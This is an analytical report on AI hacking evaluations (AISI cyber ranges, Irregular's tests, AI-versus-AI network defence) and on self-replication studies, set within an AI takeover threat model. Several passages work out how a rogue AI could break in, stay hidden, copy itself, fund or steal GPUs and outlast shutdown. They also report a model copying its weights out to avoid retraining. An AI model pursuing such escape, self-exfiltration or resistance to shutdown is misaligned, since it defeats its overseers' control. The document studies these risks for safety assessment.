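A reply to Hua's post quotes Anthropic as saying that it deliberately did not train Claude Opus 5 on security tasks, but that the model still improved substantially at them as it became more capable in general. Opus 5 came close to another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, at finding flaws, but remained well behind at turning them into working attacks.

That split makes sense, because finding a flaw is close to debugging, while exploiting it means making the program do a specific thing it was built not to do, despite other defences. Few ordinary programming jobs offer practice at exploiting flaws.

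Opus 5 is also some evidence against Hua's view. The same reply quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 5 gets around restrictions about as often as Mythos 5 does, so this habit evidently isn't enough to make a model excellent at exploits. Hua answered that the figure comes from monitoring models in use rather than in training, and that Opus 5 may have had less practice overall. The two models also differ in other ways, so their gap in exploit skill can't be attributed to security training alone.

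Taken with the Kimi result, this suggests that hacking can be only partly separated from coding. The skill of finding flaws seems to come with coding, and developers are unlikely to be able to remove it from a model that people will pay to fix their software. The skill of exploiting flaws depends more on what developers include in training or leave out. But K3.1 Pro still wrote working exploits for about four in five of the flaws in Moonshot's test when the security material was left out of its training, so leaving it out doesn't make a model safe.

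Hacking is also hard for a filter, or a government, to separate from ordinary coding. In June 2026 a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers for about three weeks. Riegler and colleagues report that, as Anthropic understood it, the order was a response to a way around the safeguards that essentially consisted of asking a model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Coding assistants get such requests every day, so a training filter strict enough to exclude them would also exclude much of what makes the assistants useful.

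The second premise of the objection from code therefore looks mostly right. But none of these experiments covers all of hacking. In Moonshot's test, the model had the source code and a hint, and writing an exploit for a known flaw falls far short of getting into a guarded network and staying there unnoticed.

Filtering might still delay hacking skills in open models, but so far there is little sign that it delays them much. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro a little over four months after Mythos 5, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two did about equally well on three new simulated networks. So even with security material removed from its training, the open model's lag was near the short end of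 the estimated range. Anyone who downloads the model can also try to add the missing training. Hua suspects that this would not take much. He thinks a version of Mythos Preview that had never cheated in training could overtake the original with only a bit of extra security practice.

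## Tests of hacking skill on simulated networks and real software

An intruder who wants a company's research files has to write exploits, map the network, collect passwords, move from machine to machine and recover whenever something fails. AISI builds tests that cover all of these steps. In December 2026 it reported that two models had beaten its hardest test the first time the test was used.

### How a cyber range works

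The older kind of test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model breaks into a single program or machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. But these challenges test skills one at a time, and a real attack chains dozens of steps together.

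A cyber range is a simulated network built to test attackers. Testers connect virtual machines and give them accounts, files and security settings like those of a real organisation. They then give the AI agent its own machine with standard security tools and tell it what to steal or take control of. The attempt ends when the agent succeeds or runs out of time or tokens.

In The Last Ones, AISI's best-known range, the agent has to copy sensitive data out of a protected database. The Decoder describes a network of about 20 machines in four sections, where the agent starts without a username or password. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the steps form nine milestones and that one attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. No model can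 read that much at once, so software condenses the older parts of the record during the attempt.

Counting steps makes failed attempts informative too. One model may regularly get ten steps further than another even if neither ever finishes.

The Last Ones is an easy target in some important ways. The network has weak defenses, and its designers deliberately built a route through it. Nobody watches for intruders, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms.

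### The first models to finish The Last Ones

In March 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency, reported that no public model could complete a realistic simulated attack on a company. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises its findings. Over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 per full attempt. They did much worse at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and at managing several processes at once.

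Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones a few weeks later. The table also includes results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, and from Woodward and Rogoyski's account of the British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July.

| Model | Reported | Attempts that finished | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
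| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | by May 2026 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that are close together. A model with a true success rate of 30% would finish from one to five attempts out of ten about 92% of the time, so the gap between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is very weak evidence that either is better. Such a model would finish six or more only about 5% of the time, so the newer version of Mythos Preview was probably better than the first.

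The spread of the skill matters more than which model ranks first. OpenAI matched Anthropic within weeks, and by July an open-weight model, which anyone can download, had finished the range once. AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

A 30% success rate could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If the attacker can try five times without anyone noticing, the chance that at least one attempt works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. On a monitored network, the first failed attempt might alert the owner, who could then block that way in. The same model could therefore be much more dangerous to a company that never checks its logs than to one that does.

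### Industrial control systems

Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. This matters for the digital route because an AI that could take over such systems might do physical damage without robots.

Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower in April. It got stuck in the parts of the range that resemble an ordinary office network, so the failure was almost no evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that the newer version was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

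AISI describes both ranges as small, undefended networks where the attacker already has initial access. Three successes in such a network fall short of taking over a working power station, where engineers may notice strange behaviour and switch to manual control. Breaking into a plant's computers also takes much less knowledge than running the plant. Even so, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that the UK will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

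### How fast the skill is growing

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. AISI estimates horizons from a collection of self-contained hacking tasks and uses a success rate of 80%. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. If horizons double every d months, then after t months

horizon = starting horizon × 2^(t/d)

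The table gives four estimates of d. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested ten security professionals for comparison, and its estimate appears in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated the last estimate in the table from data on software tasks collected by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
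|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | hacking | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | hacking | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | hacking | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| METR data, since late 2024 | software | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Going from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes about 4.9 doublings, or 23 months at 4.7 months each, but Mythos Preview came out about half a year after Sonnet 4.5.

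That comparison is rough because it rests on six tasks, for which AISI has few human timings. For most of the tasks in its collection, AISI relied on experts' guesses of how long they would take. Its doubling time is less fragile than this suggests, since the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

A bigger problem is that the tasks have become too easy. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget for The Last Ones, because without the cap the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The longest task takes a human only 12 hours. Any doubling time calculated from these tasks is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

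These scores also depend on the software around the model. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison in which one model's pass rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the agent software. AISI uses a simple agent to measure its time horizons, so a determined attacker with better software could probably do more with the same model.

### Zero Energy

AISI needed a harder target, so it spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), nobody planted a way in, so a model had to find one that the designers did not know about or had not meant to leave.

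Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped build the network and the NCSC helped review its security design. The network has three separately managed parts, for corporate work, administration and research. Its defences include a special workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors individual computers for signs of attack. AISI told the agent to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows computers and gave it no further guidance.

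| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI spent the five months cited for comparison in some news stories building the test, not trying to pass it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how long a human team would need.

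Twelve successes out of twelve is a much stronger result than three out of ten. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve attempts only about 5% of the time.

How the models worked may matter even more for the objection from code. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the network, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Fixing every published weakness might stop models that can only repeat attacks from their training data, but a model that does its own security research is harder to stop that way.

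Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack would be:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to stop its models from helping with hacking.
- Protective software ran automatically, but no security team, human or AI, was watching or responding.
- A misconfigured router gave the agents access to internal systems that they should have had to reach by first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no passwords, but AISI says they effectively started as intruders who already had a foothold.
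- The Windows computers ran without one of their standard layers of protection, which did not work well on the simulated hardware.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

The agents also had no internet access, which made the task harder. The network had none of the cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines that most real companies have, so an agent had less to navigate but also fewer mistakes to exploit. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better agent software, a larger budget or some human guidance might improve them. It notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

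It is unclear how much the router mistake helped. It wasn't enough for GPT-5.6 Sol to succeed, so the rest of the attack must have been hard. But AISI cannot tell how often the Astra models would have got that far if they had started from outside, and it plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

These tests were run without the public version's safeguards, so the results may seriously overstate how much that version would help criminals. OpenAI reports that Astra, with its safeguards on, refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The missing safeguards matter less for a misaligned AI, because refusing users' requests does not prevent a model from hacking for reasons of its own. The results without safeguards are therefore the better guide to what such an AI could do, although the developer's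 monitoring might still catch it.

### Real software and the risk of overstatement

A simulated network can contain unrealistic mistakes even when nobody plants them. Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous abilities, avoids such mistakes by using current off-the-shelf software and hardware. Its FrontierCyber test has 226 challenges, each with a goal that testers can verify and no prepared way to reach it. Some challenges require the model to find a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it.

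Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates, grouped by how hard the company had predicted each challenge would be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

The older model did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and the newer one did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels evidently don't match what models find difficult. Irregular doesn't say how many challenges were Elite, so the zeros in the Elite row are hard to interpret. The overall rise from 34 to 86 doesn't depend on the labels.

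GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days during the test. One, which affects even the latest version of a widely used database system, let it run commands on a server. Another let it run its own code inside a common web browser. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. A third let a phone app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. Irregular is reporting all the flaws to the organisations that can fix them.

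AI's hacking skill carries over from simulations to products that people use. Woodward and Rogoyski note Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser on its own. In April, AISI also found that the model was a clear improvement over earlier ones, but its simulated networks had no active defenders, so it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

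Similar caution applies to GPT-6 Astra. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits on which Kimi K3 had scored 32% in July. But it scored 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Either way, the lower score is a better guide to how the model would do against newly discovered flaws.

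Criminals don't seem to need the more advanced skills yet. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC saw AI-assisted attacks increase markedly from September, but that the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI uses a document called the Preparedness Framework to decide what precautions a model needs. Critical is its top level of risk. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

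- It can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working exploits, without human help.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced it could not rule out this level for Astra, then still in development. It paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. AISI says its results support the rating because the models met the second condition in Zero Energy.

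The first condition has less support. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This may not contradict AISI's result, because the two organisations tested different things and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices but had nobody on duty, so a bank's security chief might not call it hardened.

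Each condition covers only breaking in, so a model can reach the Critical level without being able to stay hidden, keep its access or gain anything lasting from it. The rating is good evidence for the second premise of the objection from code, that training produces skill at hacking, but much weaker evidence for the third, that hacking gives an AI a lasting foothold.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

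*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, June 2026) reports 20 experiments in which an AI defender had 30 minutes to secure a network before an AI attacker arrived. The two then worked against each other for about five and a half hours. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five hacking groups linked to governments. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a much smaller model made by Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work.

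The attackers won all ten experiments on a network modelled on a technology company. The defenders held out or reached a stalemate in all ten experiments on a military range with two separate organisations.

The layout of the networks explains much of the difference. On the company network, an attacker who got into one machine could reach many others, and some equipment and security tools still had their default passwords. The military range had internal barriers between its sections, which kept attackers in the outer zone even after more than 80,000 password guesses. One attacker found a working password, but a firewall stopped it from getting further.

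A better defender limited the damage but didn't change who won. On the company network, attackers took over an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 defended it and 9.8 when alias2-mini did.

Comparing two networks can't establish Balassone and colleagues' conclusion that layout alone decided the outcome, especially since one network also had much weaker passwords. Runs with opposite verdicts could also have similar results. In one of the attackers' ten wins, the attacker took only two machines, both firewalls. An attacker also took two machines in one of the defenders' ten successes, after the defender's session had ended.

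In earlier experiments without a defender, an AI attacker eventually took over the whole military range, after about 48 hours of work spread over several sessions. The company network took about four hours. Barriers inside the network may mainly delay an attacker, which helps if somebody uses the time to respond. Balassone and colleagues doubt that longer sessions would have changed their results, because the attackers on the military range had run out of new approaches and were repeating the same scans.

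Some of the AI defenders' own actions also helped the attackers. One defender left a readable password on computers it had just secured, and others locked themselves out of their own machines. In eight of the ten experiments on the company network, attackers took over the defenders' monitoring system and used it to control other computers. Defenders also have to be more careful than attackers about breaking things, because they have to keep the business running. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from the NCSC's Dave Chismon that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

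Opus 4.6 had completed only half of The Last Ones on average, so a model like GPT-6.2 Astra might do far better on the military range. Zero Energy can't settle this, because the barrier between the outside and the inside stopped Opus 4.6, and the router mistake let the Astra models skip it.

### Staying hidden, and for how long

Limited evidence suggests that stealth is a weakness. In Irregular's set of narrower tasks, GPT-6 Astra raised the average success rate from 94% to 100% on attacking simulated networks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. It scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The set has only 22 tasks, and only a handful of them test evasion.

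None of the attackers in Balassone and colleagues' experiments disguised its traffic or erased its traces, even when imitating groups known for doing so. Defenders usually took between 8 minutes and a little over two hours to notice them, but in three experiments they never did. The NCSC had likewise found in March that attacks by AI models tended to be fairly easy to detect.

Part of this may reflect a lack of practice rather than a lack of ability. A model trained on ranges where triggering alarms carries no penalty gets no training signal to avoid them, and developers could change that by penalising detection. For now, no range in AISI's series measures whether a model can break in undetected.

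GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted less than two days, and nobody was looking for it. Staying hidden for months would be harder than staying hidden for hours. If a network's owner has a 1% chance of discovering an intruder on any given day, the intruder has a 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 16%, chance of lasting 180 days. If the daily chance of discovery is 0.1%, the intruder's chance is about 84%. An AI with footholds in many networks could lose some and keep the rest, unless finding one helped investigators find the others.

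The tests also end once the agent has broken in. The Last Ones ends when the data leaves the database, and Zero Energy ends when the agent has the administrator's credentials. A spy might have most of what it wanted by then. An AI seeking power would still have to turn its access into something it could keep, such as money or computers to run on, before the owner shut it out. On the company network in Balassone and colleagues' experiments, two of the defenders changed the central system's passwords before the attack began, and the attackers they faced never got beyond three machines.

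## Tests of whether an AI could keep itself running without its developer

An AI that breaks into a company's network still runs on computers that its developer or a customer controls. If they switch it off, it loses everything it gained. To prevent this, the AI needs a copy of itself running somewhere they can't reach.

METR called this danger "rogue replication" in 2024. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, summarise METR's threat model as AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such an AI would have to get through four stages:

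- **Obtaining the model.** The AI needs a copy of its own weights, meaning its parameters.
- **Obtaining computing power and money.** It needs machines with GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and it has to rent, buy or steal them.
- **Setting up.** It has to move the files, install the software and get the copy running.
- **Persisting.** It has to keep the copy running through faults and through people's efforts to shut it down.

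The first stage is trivial for an open-weight model. A closed model such as Claude or GPT would have to steal its weights from its developer, unless it could run secretly on the developer's machines.

### RepliBench

In 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of 20 task families covering all four stages. In some tasks, the model has to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks results on 11 of the evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

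The leading models of 2025 did best at getting computing power and money, and worse at setting up copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines. The tasks are simplified, and AISI warns that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate in the real world.

RepliBench also tests each skill separately. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of the four stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time. Some scores also count a task as passed if any one of ten attempts succeeds. By that measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time on 15 of the 20 task families, but a model that succeeds on only 7% of single attempts would score 52%.

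### Copying onto machines the AI can already use

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University tested the setting-up stage earlier, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They told two open-weight models to copy themselves on the machine already running them. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama 3.1 70B in five. In one failed trial, the AI identified a possible conflict between two programs and shut down the server running its own model.

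Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 AI systems in a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Each system had to copy itself to a separate virtual machine with a GPU, using login details the researchers supplied. The researchers left some required software off the installation list, so the AI had to work out what was missing. Eleven systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, including one with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer.

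*SOCK* (2025) grades such tasks by difficulty, from copying a file on one machine to copying onto a neighbouring machine. Across eight models, 65% of model-task pairs succeeded. These tasks are routine for a system administrator. They matter because an AI could not keep itself running without them, but "red line" is a strong term for copying files to a machine that the researchers have already unlocked.

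In the Fudan trials, researchers told the agents to replicate. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes a test that instead gave agents ordinary jobs on a realistic server cluster, such as keeping a service available as demand changed. Air and colleagues report that more than half of the models tried to replicate under this kind of pressure. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) still put most models in its lowest risk zone for self-replication, and only some reasoning models in the middle one.

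The laboratory made the task harder in an updated edition by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026). The agent had to keep its service available while an automated process repeatedly shut down copies of it. Starting more copies in the same place didn't help, because the process removed those too. The agent had to set up a separate service that the process didn't touch.

Only 7 of the 21 model variants ever managed this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, at 70%. Mistral Small 3.1 started new copies in every trial but always in the wrong place. Most of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the low scores are weak evidence about current models. The agents had permission to create services and instructions to keep theirs running, so the successes aren't evidence of rebellion.

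### Breaking in and then copying

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined hacking and copying in one test. They gave each agent a single prompt naming a server to attack. The server had GPUs, no defences and one planted flaw that led to a working username and password. The agent had to break in, copy the model's files onto the server, start the model and check that it answered.

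Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead. The table leaves out runs where the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Took full control of server | Copied the model | Started it | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
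| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 |

Claude Opus 4 broke in every time but almost never got a copy working. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 got a copy working in 81% of runs, and all of the improvement was in the steps after the break-in. OpenAI's models also improved quickly. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, succeeded in 12 of 36 runs. The leading models of late 2026 would probably do better.

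The Qwen results aren't strictly comparable, because those models had to pass the copying to a second agent. With Qwen3.5-122B, the second agent started in only half of the runs where the first had taken control. Air and colleagues attribute most of the later failures to slow file transfers and full context windows (the text a model can consider at once), "rather than capability limits". That explanation seems generous to the models, since an AI that loses track of a long file transfer in a laboratory would lose track of it elsewhere too.

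They also showed that a copy can make further copies. Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different flaw each time. Nobody intervened, but the researchers had set up each machine in advance with the address of the next target. In repeated lab trials, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. At those rates, it would get through all three about 0.1% of the time with one attempt at each, though an AI that could retry would do much better.

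### Which stages remain untested

| Test | Obtaining the model | Computing power and money | Setting up | Persisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench | simplified tasks | simplified tasks | simplified tasks | simplified tasks |
| Fudan, 2024 | supplied | supplied | tested | staged demonstrations |
| Fudan, 2025 | supplied | supplied, with login | tested | staged demonstrations |
| Shanghai, 2026 | supplied | supplied | tested, with ready-made software | tested against an automated process |
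| Palisade, 2026 | supplied | hacked from a weak server; no money needed | tested | not tested |

The tests have three gaps. No leading model had to steal its real weights from its developer. Nothing opposed the copies once they were running, except for the automated process in Shanghai. And outside RepliBench's simplified tasks, no AI had to pay for anything.

These tests also measure ability rather than inclination. Air and colleagues note that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

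Developers have meanwhile relaxed their rules on self-replication. Anthropic's safety policy once listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays a release. The timing is awkward because both companies' models improved quickly on Palisade's test.

### What it would cost to rent the computers

Suppose that a rogue AI wants to run 100 copies of itself around the clock on rented machines. It breaks even if

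income per copy per hour = GPUs per copy × rental price per GPU per hour

Qwen3.5-122B needs two of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, and Qwen3.6-27B needs one older A100. In May 2026, according to Air and colleagues, the two H100s cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, and the A100 cost $1 to $2.

The last row of the table is an estimate for a model the size of Kimi K3. It assumes that each of the 2.8 trillion parameters takes half a byte, so the weights fill 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 of them would be just enough to store the weights. The estimate uses 24, which leaves about half a terabyte of memory for running the model.

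| Model | GPUs for 100 copies | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100 A100s | $100–200 | $0.9–1.8 million |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 200 H100s | $500–800 | $4.4–7.0 million |
| Kimi K3 size | 2,400 H100s | $6,000–9,600 | $53–84 million |

These figures assume that May 2026 prices still hold and that the AI gets no bulk discounts and has no other costs. They also assume that each copy has its own GPUs, although one set of GPUs can run many agents at once. If 24 H100s could run 50 agents of Kimi K3's size, 100 agents would need only 48 GPUs and cost $1.1 million to $1.7 million a year. Each agent could cover its share by earning less than $2 an hour.

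Human hackers have stolen far more than any of these sums, so the cost of renting machines alone probably wouldn't stop an AI that could steal as well as they do. Honest work may be a worse source of income than it looks, because anyone can legally run the same open-weight model at the same cost, and competition would push the price of its work down towards the cost of the computing. A rogue AI would also have to hide its identity from its customers and from the companies renting it machines, and any of those companies could close its account.

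### Stealing the computers instead

An AI that hacks into other people's GPUs doesn't have to pay to rent them. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is then finding enough servers that have suitable GPUs, are reachable from the internet and have flaws the model can exploit. Only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have such GPUs, though that fraction is growing and capable models are getting smaller.

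A rough calculation suggests that an AI could keep spreading even if most of its attempts to copy itself failed. The number of copies grows if each copy makes more than one new copy before the server's owner finds and removes it. Air and colleagues put the time needed for one replication at 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. A copy that made one attempt an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts, so the number of copies would grow if more than about 0.4% of attempts succeeded. At the 6% success rate that Qwen3.5-122B achieved against its third laboratory target, each copy would make about 14 more. The success rate hardly matters if there are plenty of targets, but the AI would soon use up a small supply of poorly secured GPU servers.

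The ten-day figure probably overstates how long a copy would last. It comes from ordinary intrusions, where the intruder may use very little of a machine's capacity. A copy of a large model would take over an expensive GPU server that its owner rents out or needs for work, and the owner might notice within hours. If copies lasted only five hours, they would need a 20% success rate, and Palisade's targets were much easier than real ones. Companies and governments could also tighten security on GPU servers once they knew what was happening.

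### Whether this skill comes with coding

Setting up a server looks much like the work coding agents practise in training. The agent installs packages, reads error messages, edits configuration files and tries again. In the 32 systems Pan and colleagues tested, success at replication correlated with scores on general tests of coding (0.695) and language (0.709). With so few systems, the true value of a correlation near 0.7 could be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.84, so the data can't show which skill matters more. Better models tend to be better at everything, and success correlated almost as strongly (0.694) with the average score across all the tests.

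The Claude results suggest that hacking and server skills can develop at different times. Opus 4 could break into Palisade's server in every run, but Claude couldn't reliably set up copies until two versions later. Moonshot trained a model with and without security material, but nobody has published a similar experiment for server administration, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic trained for this skill or got it as a by-product of better coding. Either way, Claude gained it in less than a year, which suggests that setting up copies won't delay the digital route for long.

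An AI may need coding skill less for staying online than for copying itself. A coding task ends when the tests pass, and Palisade's runs ended when the copy answered. A rogue deployment would have to pay bills, replace lost machines and deal with suspicious suppliers for months, while people tried to find it. Developers could train agents on long-running business tasks that teach some of these skills, but no published test has measured whether an AI can keep itself running while people try to stop it.

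## Digital and physical skill compared

The objection from code depends on AI becoming good with computers well before it becomes good at physical tasks. If both skills arrive within months of each other, the industrial route to power opens about as soon as the digital one, and hacking skill brings takeover hardly any closer. In 2025, digital skill was far ahead and improving much faster. In 2026, robots began improving quickly too, partly because models that write code turned out to be able to control robot arms.

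### METR's comparison of domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared time horizons for several kinds of skill. METR took existing benchmarks, estimated how long each task takes a person, and fitted a curve to each model's success rate to find the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. AISI uses an 80% success rate for its hacking time horizons.

Driving has no list of tasks, so METR used drivers' reports of how far Tesla's self-driving software goes before a person takes over. If a person has to take over every m minutes on average, at random moments, then

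chance of driving t minutes without help = e^(−t/m)

This falls to 50% at t = m × ln 2. A car that needs help once an hour on average therefore has a time horizon of about 42 minutes.

| Domain | 50% time horizon, first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40–100 times shorter | similar |
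| Driving (Tesla) | – | about 20 months |

Models were about two years behind at using websites, even though this is a digital skill. In one of the two benchmarks, more than three-quarters of a sample of failures included inaccurate mouse clicks, often by models that had a sound plan.

The driving figure is based on Tesla's software alone. Owners might turn it on only where they expect it to handle the driving, and METR thinks Tesla's rival Waymo is probably far ahead.

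METR has since updated the software figures in a November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5, from August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. That is a 17-fold increase in 13 months, though METR added harder tasks in between. At the rate for driving, the horizon would have grown by about 57% in those 13 months.

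METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human timings could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed doubling times by less than 10%.

### How long a lag lasts

Physical skill can trail digital skill in two ways. It may start from a lower level and grow at the same rate, as computer use did in METR's data. If its horizon is k times shorter and both horizons double every d months, then

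lag = d × log₂(k)

With k = 50 and d = 4 months, the lag is about 23 months, no matter how far both skills advance.

Physical skill may also grow more slowly, as driving did. Suppose both skills start at the same level, but digital skill doubles every 4 months and physical skill every 20. Each doubling then adds 16 months to the lag. The table shows how many years each skill takes to reach a longer horizon, starting from a digital horizon of one hour.

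| Target horizon | Digital skill | Physical skill, 50 times lower but growing as fast | Physical skill, same start but slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.0 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 1.8 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
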